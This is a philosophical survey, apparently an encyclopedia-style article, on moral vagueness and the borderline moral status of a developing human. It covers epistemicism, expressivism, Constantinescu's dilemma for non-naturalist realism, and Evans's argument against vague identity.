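A naturally privileged property does not keep the reference of a moral term stable in every possible situation. Hawthorne imagines a long series of possible worlds, each almost the same as the next, that runs from one where "morally good" refers to moral goodness to one where it refers to being made of gorgonzola. Somewhere in the series, a tiny difference must change the reference. Believers in reference magnets therefore have to assume that our own community is not near such a point. That seems fair, since nobody has any reason to think that our moral terms are close to referring to something else.

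It is harder to explain why the boundary is hidden. Nobody knows how to improve our perception of moral boundaries in the way that better instruments improve our measurement of a rod. If full moral status begins at a point that stands out from all its neighbours, it is strange that no amount of reflection makes any point in the embryo series look special.

### Whether a moral fact can be unknowable

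Every version of the view implies that there are moral facts nobody can discover. Dougherty's example is the number of cents a person must be prepared to spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be on time. It is hard to imagine how reflection or debate could reveal an exact figure. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that moral facts must be able to guide action. A fact that nobody can know seems unable to do so, because nobody can base a decision on it.

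Constantinescu makes the related point that something is a reason for a person to act in a certain way only if they could use it to justify the action, at least if their reasoning abilities were improved as far as possible. It seems almost empty to call something a reason if nobody could ever act on it.

Hawthorne answers that the unknowable facts come from logic, not from anything peculiar to epistemicism. Steps 1 to 4 above established that there is a last day without full status. If we add the modest claim that humans are not in a position to know, of any particular day, that it is that day, it follows that some day is the last one without full status and we cannot know that it is. The same argument can be run with nanoseconds for anyone who thinks we could identify the day. Philosophers who object to this conclusion should therefore say which rule of inference they reject, and neither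 Dougherty nor Constantinescu does.

The reply works against anyone who uses classical logic while demanding that all moral truths be knowable. But classical theories still differ over whether there is a particular truth that we are missing. A supervaluationist who equates truth with truth on every precisification can say that, although there is a last day, no statement of the form "Day *n* is the last day" is true. The epistemicist holds that one such statement is true and that we cannot know which, even though it might decide whether a killing was wrong.

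Hawthorne has another reply that is more useful to someone who has to act. Even if a person must know a fact for it to be their reason for doing something, the possibility of that fact can still affect what they do. A researcher who thinks there is a fair chance that the human at day 150 has full moral status can for that reason refuse to end the human's life, or take precautions so that the choice never arises. People often respond to ordinary unknown facts in this way. The usual reasoning about moral risk applies to borderline cases unchanged, which counts in favour of epistemicism.

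Another reply is technical, and Hawthorne does not rely on it. Suppose "Roger" names the number 1 if Hawthorne is happy and 0 if he is not. If he is a borderline case of happiness but is in fact happy, "Roger is 1" arguably expresses the fact that 1 is 1, which everybody knows. So we may know a fact under one description even if we cannot know it under another. This would hardly satisfy Constantinescu, because people who know a moral fact only under a description that hides its moral importance are no better able to use it in a justification than people who do not know it.

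### How much a hair's breadth can matter

Dougherty argues that if there is a sharp boundary between permissible and impermissible acts, the difference between them matters less than we usually think. Suppose that a certain number of milliseconds of pleasure is just enough to compensate someone for a broken toe. It is then permissible to break the toe and provide that much pleasure, but wrong to do so and provide one millisecond less. Plausibly, such a tiny difference cannot make a very important moral difference. Dougherty takes the idea from Theodore Sider, who argued that it would be unjust if slightly more or less charity decided whether a person went to heaven or hell.

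The thought is more disturbing in the incubator case. If one millisecond separates a permissible killing from an impermissible one, we have to accept one of two uncomfortable claims: that two almost identical killings call for very different reactions, or that it matters little that one of them was wrong.

Constantinescu rejects sharp boundaries on these grounds, and appeals to the principle that things cannot differ greatly in one respect without also differing greatly in whatever that respect depends on. Hawthorne gives the counterexample of fifty tables with perfectly flat tops and fifty with vanishingly small bumps. The two groups differ greatly in one respect, because all the tops in the first are perfectly flat and none in the second are, yet their matter is arranged in nearly the same way. Hawthorne adds that here too, rejecting tiny differences altogether means rejecting classical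 logic.

He agrees, though, that the worry raises a real question for ethics, and thinks we can state it without vague words such as "tiny" and "important". If a series of cases changes continuously in all physical respects, does the value on a moral scale, such as how much admiration a person deserves or how valuable a life is, also change continuously, or does it jump at certain points? In Darryl's case, the admiration he deserves might fall smoothly as his diversion gets longer, or it might drop suddenly at the exact point where the diversion becomes impermissible.

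Hawthorne is inclined towards smooth curves rather than sudden jumps for many scales. In Hawthorne's example, someone who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen improves theirs little by little, until one slight improvement makes it fantastic. It would be silly to insist that a sudden leap in pride was fitting at that moment, even if the person could not tell when it was. The boundary of "fantastic" is no more special than nearby boundaries that the word could easily have marked. If "permissible" is vague in Williamson's sense, the same may be true of its boundary.

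Suppose, using invented numbers for the embryo series, that the seriousness of killing the human rises steadily from 40 on day 140 to 60 on day 160. If "full moral status" begins on day 150, it begins when seriousness reaches 50, and a killing a millisecond earlier is practically as bad. Dougherty is then right that the boundary is not very important, though the killing may still be very serious on either side of it. If there is a cliff, seriousness might instead stay at 40 until day 150 and then jump to 60.

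Hawthorne does not think epistemicists have to accept the smooth picture. Perhaps the meanings of "permissible" and "deserves blame" are linked, so that any shift in one brings a shift in the other, and the cliff always coincides with the boundary. The cliff also need not be high. If one father only just acts permissibly and another only just acts impermissibly, neither knows which he has done. The first may have shown that he is not reliably careful. The second does not know he is doing wrong, so he is not as bad as someone who does. It would be a caricature to say that the first deserves praise and the second condemnation.

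The link between words seems more plausible for moral status than for kitchens, because full moral status is by definition a stringent protection against being killed. But if slightly different habits of speech would have given us a slightly different scale, with its sharp boundary on another day, it is hard to see why the boundary on our own scale should matter so much. A robust realist who believes in a single natural boundary avoids this problem, because on that view the tiny physical change at the boundary coincides with the start of something morally special. This realist version of the view therefore best preserves the importance of full moral status, but on Williamson's account of vagueness it implies that moral status is not vague.

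### Why moral questions seem to stay open

The way borderline moral cases feel may be evidence for a hidden boundary. In *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, Sud describes a woman called Regina who has promised to go to a friend's party. On the way, a stranger asks for help that would make her miss it. Over a series of such cases, the stranger's need grows in tiny steps from trivial to serious. Somewhere in the middle, it becomes unclear whether Regina should keep her promise.

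Once we have counted Harry's hairs and judged him borderline bald, it is odd to go on wondering whether he is *really* bald. Sud says the judgment closes the question. But someone who knows everything relevant about Regina's situation, and expects never to find the answer, can still sensibly wonder what she should do. Sud calls cases like Regina's "quasi-borderline", because they come in the middle of a sorites series but lack the usual feeling that there is no fact of the matter.

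Ignorance alone does not explain the difference. Nobody can find out the seventeenth significant digit of the temperature at the hottest point inside the sun, but it is not confused to be curious about it. Ruth Chang brings out the contrast in another way. Someone who has to sort people into the bald and the not bald would happily toss a coin over a borderline case, but few people would toss a coin to decide which of two acts is morally better and then consider the matter closed.

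Ryan Wasserman trusts this feeling and argues that we can vindicate it only if evaluative properties are natural in Lewis's sense. Morality would then have a hidden dividing line, but baldness would not. This fits the magnet view well, but it is less helpful to someone who, like Williamson, explains all vagueness as ignorance. People don't usually stop wondering about a question because they don't know the answer, so such a person can easily explain why we still wonder about Regina, but not why we stop wondering about Harry.

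Sud objects that positing a hidden line doesn't explain why the line is hidden, or why people find the sorites reasoning about Regina so tempting. He prefers to explain the feeling by our purposes in asking questions. On his theory, vague concepts come with inconsistent rules. By the rules for "bald", a man with no hairs is bald, a man with 50,000 is not, and one hair never makes a difference. The easiest way to avoid contradicting ourselves is to stop asking about cases in the middle. We lose nothing by doing this with Harry, because we can ask how many hairs he has and learn all we wanted to know.

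Regina cannot drop her question so easily, because she has to do something, and ignoring the question is only another way of choosing. She also cannot replace it with a more precise one. If someone invents exact notions *ought1* and *ought2* and tells her that they recommend different acts, she still has to decide which to follow. Her question therefore stays open whether or not it has a hidden answer. Sud concludes that there is no hidden fact about what Regina ought to do, just as there is none about Harry, and that we should learn to live with the perplexity.

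His theory of inconsistent rules is controversial, but he notes that one can accept the point about Regina without accepting the theory. That point alone weakens the case for a hidden boundary, since people who have to act would keep wondering even if there were no boundary to find. It also helps defenders of worldly indeterminacy, who otherwise struggle to explain why anyone would keep looking for an answer that does not exist.

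Sud's claim is mainly about what a person ought to do, all things considered, and he allows that people can close borderline questions about other evaluative words, such as "generous". Questions about moral status could be of either kind. Someone classifying stages of human development might be content to record only the human's age and capacities. But someone who must decide whether to end the human's life on day 150 will still want to know whether doing so would be wrong.

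## The view that vagueness counts against robust moral realism

As Schoenfield grants, anyone who finds worldly indeterminacy as unacceptable as the other two accounts can turn her argument around:

1. If robust realism is true and there is moral vagueness, the vagueness is semantic, epistemic or worldly.
2. A robust realist cannot make any of these accounts work.
3. So either robust realism is false or there is no moral vagueness.

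Someone who is sure that day 150 is a borderline case must then give up robust realism. A realist can instead deny that anything is morally vague, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought moral questions always have right answers. Constantinescu replies that moral words show all the usual signs of vagueness. For example, drawing 5,000 millilitres of blood from someone for a test is clearly wrong and drawing a single millilitre is fine, yet one millilitre less never seems to make the difference.

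Another way to deny moral vagueness is to say that if it is unclear whether an act is wrong, people ought to avoid it, which makes it wrong after all. Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, answers that it is often unclear which option is the safe one. In the incubator case, for example, refusing to kill the human at day 150 may mean that several other people die.

### Vagueness as a defence of realism

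Some realists had hoped that vagueness would help them answer opponents, who have long appealed to moral disagreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts, Sextus Empiricus concluded from people's conflicting opinions that nothing is good or bad by nature. Some modern versions of the argument rely on "radical" disagreement, which would persist even if everyone were well informed, unbiased and careful. If there are moral facts, it is puzzling that such people would not eventually agree about them.

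In 1994 Russ Shafer-Landau suggested that realists could solve the puzzle by no longer assuming that morality is entirely determinate. Where no answer is uniquely correct, even ideal judges may disagree. Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion in 2011. People who argue about whether an act is wrong may mistakenly assume that it must either be wrong or not be wrong, and without this assumption they might often stop disagreeing. Dougherty quotes a related but much earlier idea from Samuel Clarke's lectures of 1704–5. Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that shade into each other, to explain how sensible people could make moral mistakes although most of morality is obvious.

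One objection is that ideal judges would agree that the case is borderline, as most people soon would about whether a one-year-old cat is a kitten. Shafer-Landau answered that people can fail to agree on a verdict without holding opposite verdicts. That is true, but people who argue about abortion usually do hold opposite verdicts. Vagueness also explains, at most, disputes about borderline cases. Someone who thinks full moral status begins at fertilization disagrees with most other people about day 1 as well as day 150.

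Parfit's diagnosis also depends on which theory of vagueness is right. On Barnes and Williams's theory, the human at day 150 either has full status or lacks it, so people are right to assume this, but they would be wrong to assume that it is settled whether the human has full status.

### Constantinescu's dilemma

Constantinescu argues that many realists cannot use this defence at all, because vagueness conflicts with their own view of moral properties. The target is non-naturalism, the form of realism on which moral properties are real but not reducible to natural ones. Constantinescu attributes seven commitments to it, all of which Shafer-Landau accepts:

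- **Cognitivism:** moral sentences express beliefs, so they can be true or false.
- **Correspondence:** moral sentences are true when they correspond to moral facts.
- **Atomism:** a moral fact consists in something's having a moral property.
- **Objectivism:** moral facts and properties do not depend on anyone's mind.
- **Supervenience:** there is no moral difference without a natural difference.
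- **Non-reductivism:** moral properties are of their own kind, and are not natural properties under another name.
- **Rationalism:** moral facts by their nature give people reasons to act.

A non-naturalist who accepts that "full moral status" is vague has to say whether the property it picks out is vague (Horn 1) or sharp (Horn 2). Constantinescu finds trouble either way:

| Horn | Account of the property | Commitment it threatens |
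|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speakers' usage helps to make the property what it is | Objectivism, or else Supervenience |
| 1 | The property covers a range of sharp properties, without exact limits | Non-reductivism |
| 2 | Moral reality is made of maximally specific moral qualities | None directly, but the view leads back to Horn 1 |
| 2 | The phrase is undecided among many sharp properties | Non-reductivism, if properties are only sets of things |
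| 2 | The property has one sharp boundary that nobody can know | Rationalism and Supervenience |

### If moral properties are vague

Stewart Shapiro gives the first account, on which speakers' conventions determine what a vague property is. A moral property of this sort would depend on people's minds, contrary to Objectivism. Shapiro replies that only the borderline cases depend on speakers, and that the clear ones are as objective as anything else.

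Constantinescu answers that the same act can be clearly permissible compared with one set of alternatives and borderline compared with another. Its permissibility would then sometimes consist in natural facts about the act alone, and sometimes partly in facts about speakers. The natural facts about the act would no longer guarantee its permissibility, which is supposed to undermine Supervenience. But facts about speakers are natural facts too, so two cases alike in every natural respect would still be alike morally. Shapiro's view does conflict with Objectivism, because speakers would still help to decide whether the human at day 150 has full status, and this is reason enough for a robust realist to reject it.

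The second account, adapted from Rosen and Smith's, holds that having full status amounts to having one or another of a range of sharp properties. David Armstrong denied that "P or Q" is a genuine property, because one thing may have it by being P and another by being Q, with nothing in common. Moral properties seem to have this problem, since people can be courageous in battle, in grief or in breaking an old habit. Constantinescu adds that if full status matches a list of natural properties in every possible case, some philosophers will conclude that it is nothing more than those properties, which would violate Non-reductivism.

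But Constantinescu concedes, crediting David Copp, that the sharp properties on the list might themselves be irreducibly moral. The threat of reduction also arises without vagueness, since anyone who accepts Supervenience can imagine a list of every possible natural way of having full status. Non-naturalists already reply that a moral property can match such a list perfectly without being identical to it. If full status is vague, what belongs on the list will also be indeterminate, so the list does not replace the vague property with a sharp one.

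Horn 1 also does not apply to the theory of worldly indeterminacy that Barnes and Williams defend. Their theory does not require properties made up of ranges, because on their view it is unsettled whether the human at day 150 has the property. A realist who adopts the theory still has to reconcile it with necessary moral truths.

### If moral properties are sharp

Someone could try to build morality out of maximally specific qualities, such as being courageous exactly as Carrie was when she saved a baby from drowning. They would then have to explain why Carrie's act and Dana's defence of a friend are both courageous, since the two acts may have little in common physically. If the acts are alike only in being courageous, the account again includes the general property of courage, which is vague. Constantinescu admits that this argument is quick and that a defender of such qualities could say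 more.

Supervaluationists usually treat a property as the set of things that a word applies to, and a set does not give anyone a reason to act. A non-naturalist could add richer properties to the theory, but then there would be a great many kinds of permissibility, all sharp, non-natural and almost the same. Constantinescu doubts that a non-naturalist can explain why reality should be like this. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but such a reality would not contradict any of the seven commitments.

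The last account holds that there is a sharp boundary that nobody can know. This is supposed to conflict with Rationalism because an unknowable fact could not justify anyone's action. A non-naturalist might reply that we know moral facts by rational intuition, so a perfect reasoner could detect the boundary. Constantinescu imagines such a reasoner, Mia, watching a therapist named Abe. Abe promised to spend the day with his family but has broken the promise because a patient is in crisis. The boundary of permissibility falls at exactly four hours. Mia praises Abe if he leaves a nanosecond before the boundary and blames him if he leaves a nanosecond after it.

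This seems unfair, and Matthew Kramer has argued on moral grounds that there can be no unknowable obligations. His argument will not persuade a non-naturalist, who holds that we discover moral facts and so cannot reject them for being unfair. Constantinescu therefore appeals to the principle that a great difference always rests on another great difference. If this principle is part of Supervenience, sharp boundaries violate Supervenience.

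The list's statement of supervenience does not include this principle, and Hawthorne's case of flat and slightly bumpy tables in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* is a counterexample to it. The principle also threatens to revive the sorites argument. If the change from a permissible killing to a wrongful one is a great moral difference, the principle implies that one millisecond of development can never bring it about. If the difference is not great, a sharp boundary does not violate the principle. Either way, the principle creates no special problem for non-naturalists.

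Constantinescu concludes only that the difficulties are real and "may not be insuperable". The dilemma gives non-naturalists good reason to avoid some accounts of vagueness, especially Shapiro's, but it does not rule out every account. The reversed version of Schoenfield's argument therefore still depends on whether worldly indeterminacy is acceptable. Even if the dilemma succeeded, it would not refute every kind of realism. Constantinescu thinks naturalists, who identify moral properties with natural ones, could accept vague moral properties without these difficulties.

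### Whether anti-realists do better

Vagueness in moral status is easiest for error theorists to handle, because they think that no being has moral status. On their view, the human lacks it on both day 150 and day 270, so there is no vagueness to explain.

Constructivists hold that moral facts come from the practices of rational agents who negotiate rules for treating one another. Constantinescu presents this as the moral counterpart of Shapiro's view. On this account, day 150 would be borderline because the negotiated rules do not cover it. The explanation is simple, but it suggests that the agents could settle the case by negotiating further. A constructivist who does not want moral status to be settled by agreement, as the voting age is, has to explain why some extensions of the rules would be mistaken.

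Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe a moral part of reality. They do not have to say whether a robust moral property is vague or sharp, but they do have to say which attitude a person expresses by calling an act borderline wrong. Baima argues that no attitude fits. Suppose that a community keeps a jar of 5,000 pennies for anyone who needs change. Jessica takes one penny on the first day, a borderline number on the second and 3,000 on the third. On the version of expressivism that Baima considers, to judge an act wrong is to approve of being angry about it. Tom, who is watching, approves of anger on the third day but not on the first. It is hard to say what he approves of on the second:

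- If he weakly approves of anger, he may just think that taking the pennies is a minor wrong.
- If he approves of having no feelings about it, he has made a moral judgement without the feeling that is supposed to go with it.
- If he is indifferent, his attitude may suit pennies, but it does not suit abortion or the human at day 150.
- If he declines to judge, he seems to be merely uncertain.

Expressivists could try to measure Tom's certainty by how strongly he approves of his own approval. Baima objects with a case adapted from Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson, in which a demon will kill your dog unless you approve of always keeping promises. The threat gives you an excellent reason to approve of your approval, but it does not make you more certain that people should always keep promises.

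Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, points out that moral uncertainty is a problem for expressivists whether or not anything is vague. Solving it would not be enough to explain vagueness either, since people can be unsure how much cash is in their wallet without thinking that the amount is vague. Gamester identifies a different problem, about truth. Expressivists often say that moral sentences can be true because calling a sentence true is just another way of asserting it. This makes it hard to say that borderline sentences are neither true nor false:

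1. Suppose "Killing the human at day 150 is wrong" is neither true nor false.
2. Since the sentence is not true, killing the human is not wrong.
3. Since killing the human is not wrong, the sentence is false.
4. This contradicts step 1.

Degrees of truth do not help, because "It is half true that the killing is wrong" would just mean that the killing is wrong to degree one half. Unknowable truths are also awkward for expressivists. When they admit that they might be mistaken, they typically mean that they would change their minds if they were better informed or more coherent, which allows for unknown moral truths but not obviously for unknowable ones. Williamson's account also makes moral terms shifty, whereas some expressivists argue for their view because it explains why moral terms are stable.

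Constantinescu suggests that expressivists could appeal to ambivalence. Someone who feels the force of both sides is right to be torn, and would think it a mistake to settle the matter by stipulation. This describes Cheryl's state of mind well. But people can also feel torn about a choice that is clearly right, such as breaking a promise to save a life, so an expressivist needs to explain how ambivalence in borderline cases is different.

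In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane extends expressivism to vague language in general and holds that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. Buchanan argues in *Underspecification and Communication* that the theory fails despite its virtues. The theory seems more natural for sorting apples by size than for moral status. Cheryl could end her indecision by picking a day, but she would not think that this had answered her question.

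### Questions that inquiry cannot resolve

Gamester proposes that expressivists start with what it is to *think* that a moral question is indeterminate. On this proposal, thinking so consists in thinking that the non-moral facts and the correct moral principles together do not warrant a verdict either way. This is itself a moral judgement, so expressivists can explain it as they explain other moral judgements.

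Gamester then offers a theory of which moral questions are indeterminate. People inquire into a moral question by trying to improve their moral outlook by their own standards, for instance by becoming better informed or more consistent. A verdict is stable if it would survive all further improvements of this kind. Then:

*determinately p* if and only if *for every reasonable inquirer, p is the only stable verdict that inquiry could lead them to.*

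A question is indeterminate if neither answer meets this condition. For day 150, this could happen in two ways. Reasonable inquirers might never reach a stable verdict, however much they learned and reflected, or some might stably conclude that the human has full status and others that it does not. Gamester (2021) had already used indeterminacy in cases of fundamental disagreement to answer the charge that expressivists are smug about their own outlook. It would be arbitrary to insist that only one of two reasonable inquirers is right.

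On this theory, the anthropologist's survey does not help Cheryl, because a plausible moral principle would not make permissibility depend on how people use a word. There is also no hidden boundary that reasonable inquirers could never find. Expressivists can say that the indeterminacy is in the world if they mean only that it is indeterminate whether the human has full status, whereas a robust realist means more than this. Both could agree that inquiry cannot settle the human's status at day 150, but only the realist would explain this by an unsettled moral fact.

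The theory can also allow the borderline zone to have a blurred edge. Suppose that on day 142 some reasonable inquirers would stably conclude that the human lacks full status, others would never reach a stable verdict, and none would stably conclude that the human has it. Gamester would say it is indeterminate whether day 142 is a borderline case.

The main risk is that too much becomes indeterminate. Some philosophers believe that a zygote has full moral status, and their belief might survive every improvement to their outlook. If they are reasonable inquirers, it is indeterminate whether the human has full status on day 1, which was supposed to be a clear case. Gamester replies that such intractable disagreements may be rare, and that we can narrow the range of outlooks that count as reasonable. But then we need to know whether these philosophers are reasonable, which for an expressivist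 is another moral question.

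## Whether Evans's argument rules out indeterminate moral status

Realists who accept Schoenfield's conclusion must hold that the world itself leaves some matters unsettled. The most famous attempt to prove that it cannot is Evans's (1978) one-page paper *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, which uses a five-line proof about identity to argue that no object really has fuzzy boundaries.

It is unclear what it would mean for a mountain to be vague in itself. But if a mountain did have fuzzy boundaries in itself, it might be indeterminate whether it is identical to some exactly bounded mass of rock that shares most of its parts. Prinz (1998), in *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology*, counts Evans's focus on identity as an advance, because it replaces an obscure thesis with one of its apparent consequences, which is easier to examine.

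### The proof

*Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity* (Williams 2008) gives an example close to the embryo series. It may be unclear whether a fertilized egg is identical to the baby born eight months later or only gave rise to it. Let *a* be the baby and *b* the egg. The symbol ∇ means "it is indeterminate whether", and λx[…] means "the property of being an x such that …".

| Line | In symbols | In words |
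|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∇(a = b) | It is indeterminate whether the baby is the egg. |
| 2 | λx[∇(x = a)]b | The egg has the property of being indeterminately identical to the baby. |
| 3 | ¬∇(a = a) | It is not indeterminate whether the baby is the baby. |
| 4 | ¬λx[∇(x = a)]a | The baby lacks the property of being indeterminately identical to the baby. |
| 5 | ¬(a = b) | The baby is not the egg. |

Line 1 is the claim Evans wants to refute, and line 2 restates it as a fact about the egg. Line 3 looks beyond dispute, since everything is determinately itself, and line 4 restates it as a fact about the baby. Line 5 follows by Leibniz's law, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. The egg has a property the baby lacks, so they are not the same thing.

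### From distinctness to contradiction

Evans says that line 5 contradicts line 1. But line 1 is the claim that the identity is unsettled, and line 5 is only the claim that it does not hold, so the two do not yet explicitly contradict each other, as Barz (2016) notes in *A Note on a Remark of Evans*. This matters for Barnes and Williams because, on their theory, a sentence can be true even though it is indeterminate whether it is true.

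Evans tries to close the gap in a final remark. He says that if "definitely" obeys a logic as strong as S5, we can put "definitely" in front of each of lines 1 to 4 and in front of Leibniz's law. It then follows that *a* is definitely not *b*, which is inconsistent with line 1. S5 is a standard logic of possibility and necessity. Applied to vagueness, it implies that whatever is indeterminate is determinately indeterminate.

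Heck (1998), in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, shows that Evans's remark confuses "it is determinate *whether* p" with "it is determinately the case *that* p". Only the second implies p. It is determinate whether the baby is the baby, so it is also determinate whether the baby is *not* the baby, because an answer to one question answers the other. If "determinate whether" implied truth, the baby would both be and not be the baby. David Lewis reportedly said that Evans withdrew this slip in correspondence.

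The repair is to take "determinately" as basic, as in the embryo series, and to define the other operators from it. The argument from S5 then runs as follows:

1. The five-line proof shows that if it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*, then *a* is not *b*.
2. This result is a matter of logic, so it holds determinately.
3. If it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*, then it is determinately indeterminate (by S5).
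4. So if it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*, then *a* is determinately not *b*.
5. But if *a* is determinately not *b*, it is not indeterminate whether *a* is *b*.

Heck objects to step 3 because it excludes higher-order vagueness. Without higher-order vagueness, we could describe a vague world without vagueness by putting "determinately" in front of everything we say, and people who think vagueness belongs to the world have no reason to grant this. Williams is less troubled by S5, since many supposed cases of indeterminate identity seem clearly indeterminate. He also thinks the gap does little to help defenders of indeterminate identity, because the idea is already in trouble if every supposed case turns out to involve two distinct things.

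Barz closes the gap without S5 by strengthening Leibniz's law. On his version, if one thing has a property that another lacks, the two are *determinately* distinct, so lines 2 and 4 imply a conclusion that contradicts line 1. Someone might object that two things could differ only indeterminately. Barz answers that this objection presupposes indeterminate identity, which is the idea in dispute. But in *Is Vague Identity Incoherent?*, Johnsen (1989) makes a similar complaint about a proof by Nathan Salmon, which relies on a version of Leibniz's law stronger than the one classical logic guarantees. A proof that uses the stronger version needs an argument that it, too, is a law of logic.

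Heck's own repair uses a rule that lets us infer "determinately p" from p, because if p is true then it is determinately true. But we may not use this rule in reasoning that starts from a supposition and later drops it. Otherwise we could suppose p, then separately suppose not-p, and conclude that every question is settled. With this rule, line 1 leads to a contradiction, so no sentence of the form "It is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*" can be true. But we cannot conclude that every identity is determinate, because that would mean dropping the supposition of line 1.

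This leaves room for vague objects in a weaker sense. Someone can refuse to assert that every identity statement about a mountain is determinate without asserting that any of them is indeterminate. Intuitionists in mathematics similarly refuse to assert that every statement is true or false, but do not say of any statement that it is neither. Heck admits that the resulting view is a kind of anti-realism, on which truth about vague objects depends on our ability to know it. A robust moral realist could hardly use it as a model for moral facts.

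### Imprecise names

Lewis thought that many readers had misunderstood Evans's aim. On his reading, Evans meant to support the view that vagueness lies in language. According to the University of Manchester's project on Lewis's correspondence, Lewis wrote several letters about this soon after Evans's article appeared. One of them, to Allen Hazen in November 1978, led to a short article by Lewis ten years later.

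Almost everyone, including Evans, accepts that some identity statements are vague because one of the names in them is imprecise. Evans's proof should not refute these statements, and it doesn't. Suppose that many slightly different masses of rock have an equal claim to the name "Kilimanjaro", and that we call one of them K1. It is indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K1. But no mass of rock is *indeterminately identical* to K1, since one of them is K1 and the others are not. The step from line 1 to line 2 therefore fails. Williams, following Lewis, compares this step to the familiar mistake of inferring that some number is only contingently eight from the fact that it is contingent whether the number of planets is eight.

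A believer in vague objects cannot explain the failure in this way. If "Kilimanjaro" refers precisely to one mountain, and the mountain itself is vague, then line 1 does seem to state a fact about that mountain. Heck adds that it doesn't help to reply that "it is indeterminate whether" is sensitive to how we refer to a thing, because the indeterminacy would then come from our ways of referring, as Evans believed.

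*Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* (2003), a survey of the debate, distinguishes two interpretations of the argument. On the first, Evans deliberately built an invalid proof to show that believers in vague objects could not say what is wrong with it. On the second, he meant the proof to be valid against anyone who thinks that an identity statement can be vague solely because of the objects. On both interpretations, his target is indeterminacy that remains when the names are precise.

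### Replies to the proof

Williams accepts that line 2 or line 4 can fail only if a name has no settled reference. But he denies that this is always the speakers' fault. To refer to something, people have to do something, such as point, and the world has to contain something definite for them to point at.

Suppose an amoeba called Sue divides. One resulting amoeba swims west and the other swims east, and we name the eastern one Sandy. Perhaps Sue survives the division, but it is unsettled whether she is the western amoeba or the eastern one. There are then two candidate worlds that differ over where Sue is. "Sandy" refers to Sue at one of them and to a new amoeba at the other. "Sue is Sandy" is therefore indeterminate, although we pointed to Sandy as carefully as anyone could. It is still true that Sandy is Sandy, but line 4 does not follow, because "Sandy" does not pick out the same amoeba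 at both worlds.

The same account fits the egg and the baby. At some candidate worlds the egg survives as the baby, and at others it ceases to exist and a new being takes its place, so it is unsettled what "the baby" refers to. Williams thinks such cases matter ethically. If a fertilized egg could survive as a baby, there is an initial case for thinking that abortion kills a person, though some philosophers hold that a being can exist before it becomes a person. But Williams's reply concedes much of what Evans wanted. He defends only the claim that identity *statements* can be indeterminate because of the world, not the claim that the identity relation between two things can itself be unsettled.

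Elizabeth Barnes's reply keeps closer to the original idea, that *a* and *b* are one thing at some candidate worlds and two at others. But if *a* and *b* are one thing, there is only one thing to look for at any other world, so Barnes replaces identity across worlds with similarity. A thing at one world has counterparts at others, which represent it there, and a single thing can have two counterparts at the same world. "Indeterminately identical to the baby" then expresses one property when we apply it to the egg and another when we deny it of the baby, so lines 2 and 4 do not show that the egg and the baby differ. Barnes and Williams already accept that a claim can be both true and indeterminate, so they need not accept the objection that if the egg and the baby could in fact be one thing, their identity was never really unsettled.

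Barnes and Williams have also defended objects with indeterminate parts. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a certain stone is part of Kilimanjaro, and let "K+" name the mountain together with the stone. If things with the same parts are identical, then Kilimanjaro is K+ if and only if the stone is part of Kilimanjaro, so it seems indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K+. They reply that there may be two vague mountains in the same place, that exactly one of them contains the stone, and that it is indeterminate which. "K+" refers to whichever mountain contains the stone, so here too indeterminacy in the world makes a name's reference indeterminate. A drawback of this reply is that it requires two mountains where we ordinarily count one.

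Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, rejects Evans's use of Leibniz's law. In his model, we can make a vague object precise in several ways, as we could by building different fences around Mount Everest. Suppose there are two ways of making everything precise. On the first, *a* and *b* become the same mass of rock, and on the second, they become different masses. Then "*a* is *b*" is true on the first and false on the second, so it is indeterminate. But it doesn't follow that *a* is not *b*, because on the first, *a* is *b*. Priest has to accept that we cannot always replace "*a*" with "*b*" after "determinately", even where "*a* is *b*" is true.

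Lewis might have said that this model makes names precise and not objects. Priest answers that each name refers to the same vague object throughout. A more pressing question is whether the relation in the model should be called identity. Priest also defines a stricter relation, which holds only between an object and itself and is never indeterminate. A follower of Evans could say that the proof was about this stricter relation. Priest can agree, because the model still contains vague objects. For example, Nepalis on one side of Everest named it "Sagarmāthā" and Tibetans on the other named it "Chomolungma". It is determinate that Sagarmāthā is Chomolungma, even though the mountain's edges are fuzzy.

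Another way to resist the last step is to use a third truth value. If "*a* is *b*" is neither true nor false, then lines 2 and 4 can be true while line 5 is not true. Terence Parsons and Peter Woodruff defend indeterminate identity by rejecting the inference from a difference in properties to distinctness. This is hard to accept. Heck thinks that saying *a* and *b* may definitely fail to share a property and still not be distinct is quite different from saying that it may be indeterminate whether they share all their properties.

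According to the Manchester project, Lewis himself thought that no one has to accept a refutation of this kind, since an opponent can always give up one of the principles behind the proof. The remaining task is to compare the drawbacks of doing so. A moral realist therefore has to find out whether accepting indeterminate moral status brings any of these drawbacks at all.

### Status without identity

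"It is indeterminate whether the human at day 150 has full moral status" is about whether a being has a property, not whether one thing is identical to another. We can still try Evans's reasoning on it. Suppose Cal, at day 150, and Ada, at day 270, are in separate incubators on the same morning.

1. It is indeterminate whether Cal has full moral status.
2. So Cal has the property of being a borderline case of full moral status.
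3. It is not indeterminate whether Ada has full moral status.
4. So Ada lacks the property of being a borderline case.
5. So Cal is not Ada.

The conclusion that Cal is not Ada, which nobody doubted, does not show that Cal's status is determinate. The reasoning also does not show that Cal at day 150 is a different being from Cal at day 270, because going from a borderline case to a clear case is an ordinary change, like gaining weight.

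The original proof works, if it does, because of line 3. Logic guarantees that everything is determinately itself, so anything only indeterminately identical to *a* differs from *a* in not being determinately identical to *a*. But logic does not guarantee that Cal determinately has full moral status, or that Cal determinately lacks it, so line 1 conflicts with nothing. Heck points out more generally that an argument against vague objects must depend on something special about identity. If similar reasoning applied to every statement, it would prove that nothing is ever indeterminate, and we could no longer read ∇ as "it is indeterminate whether".

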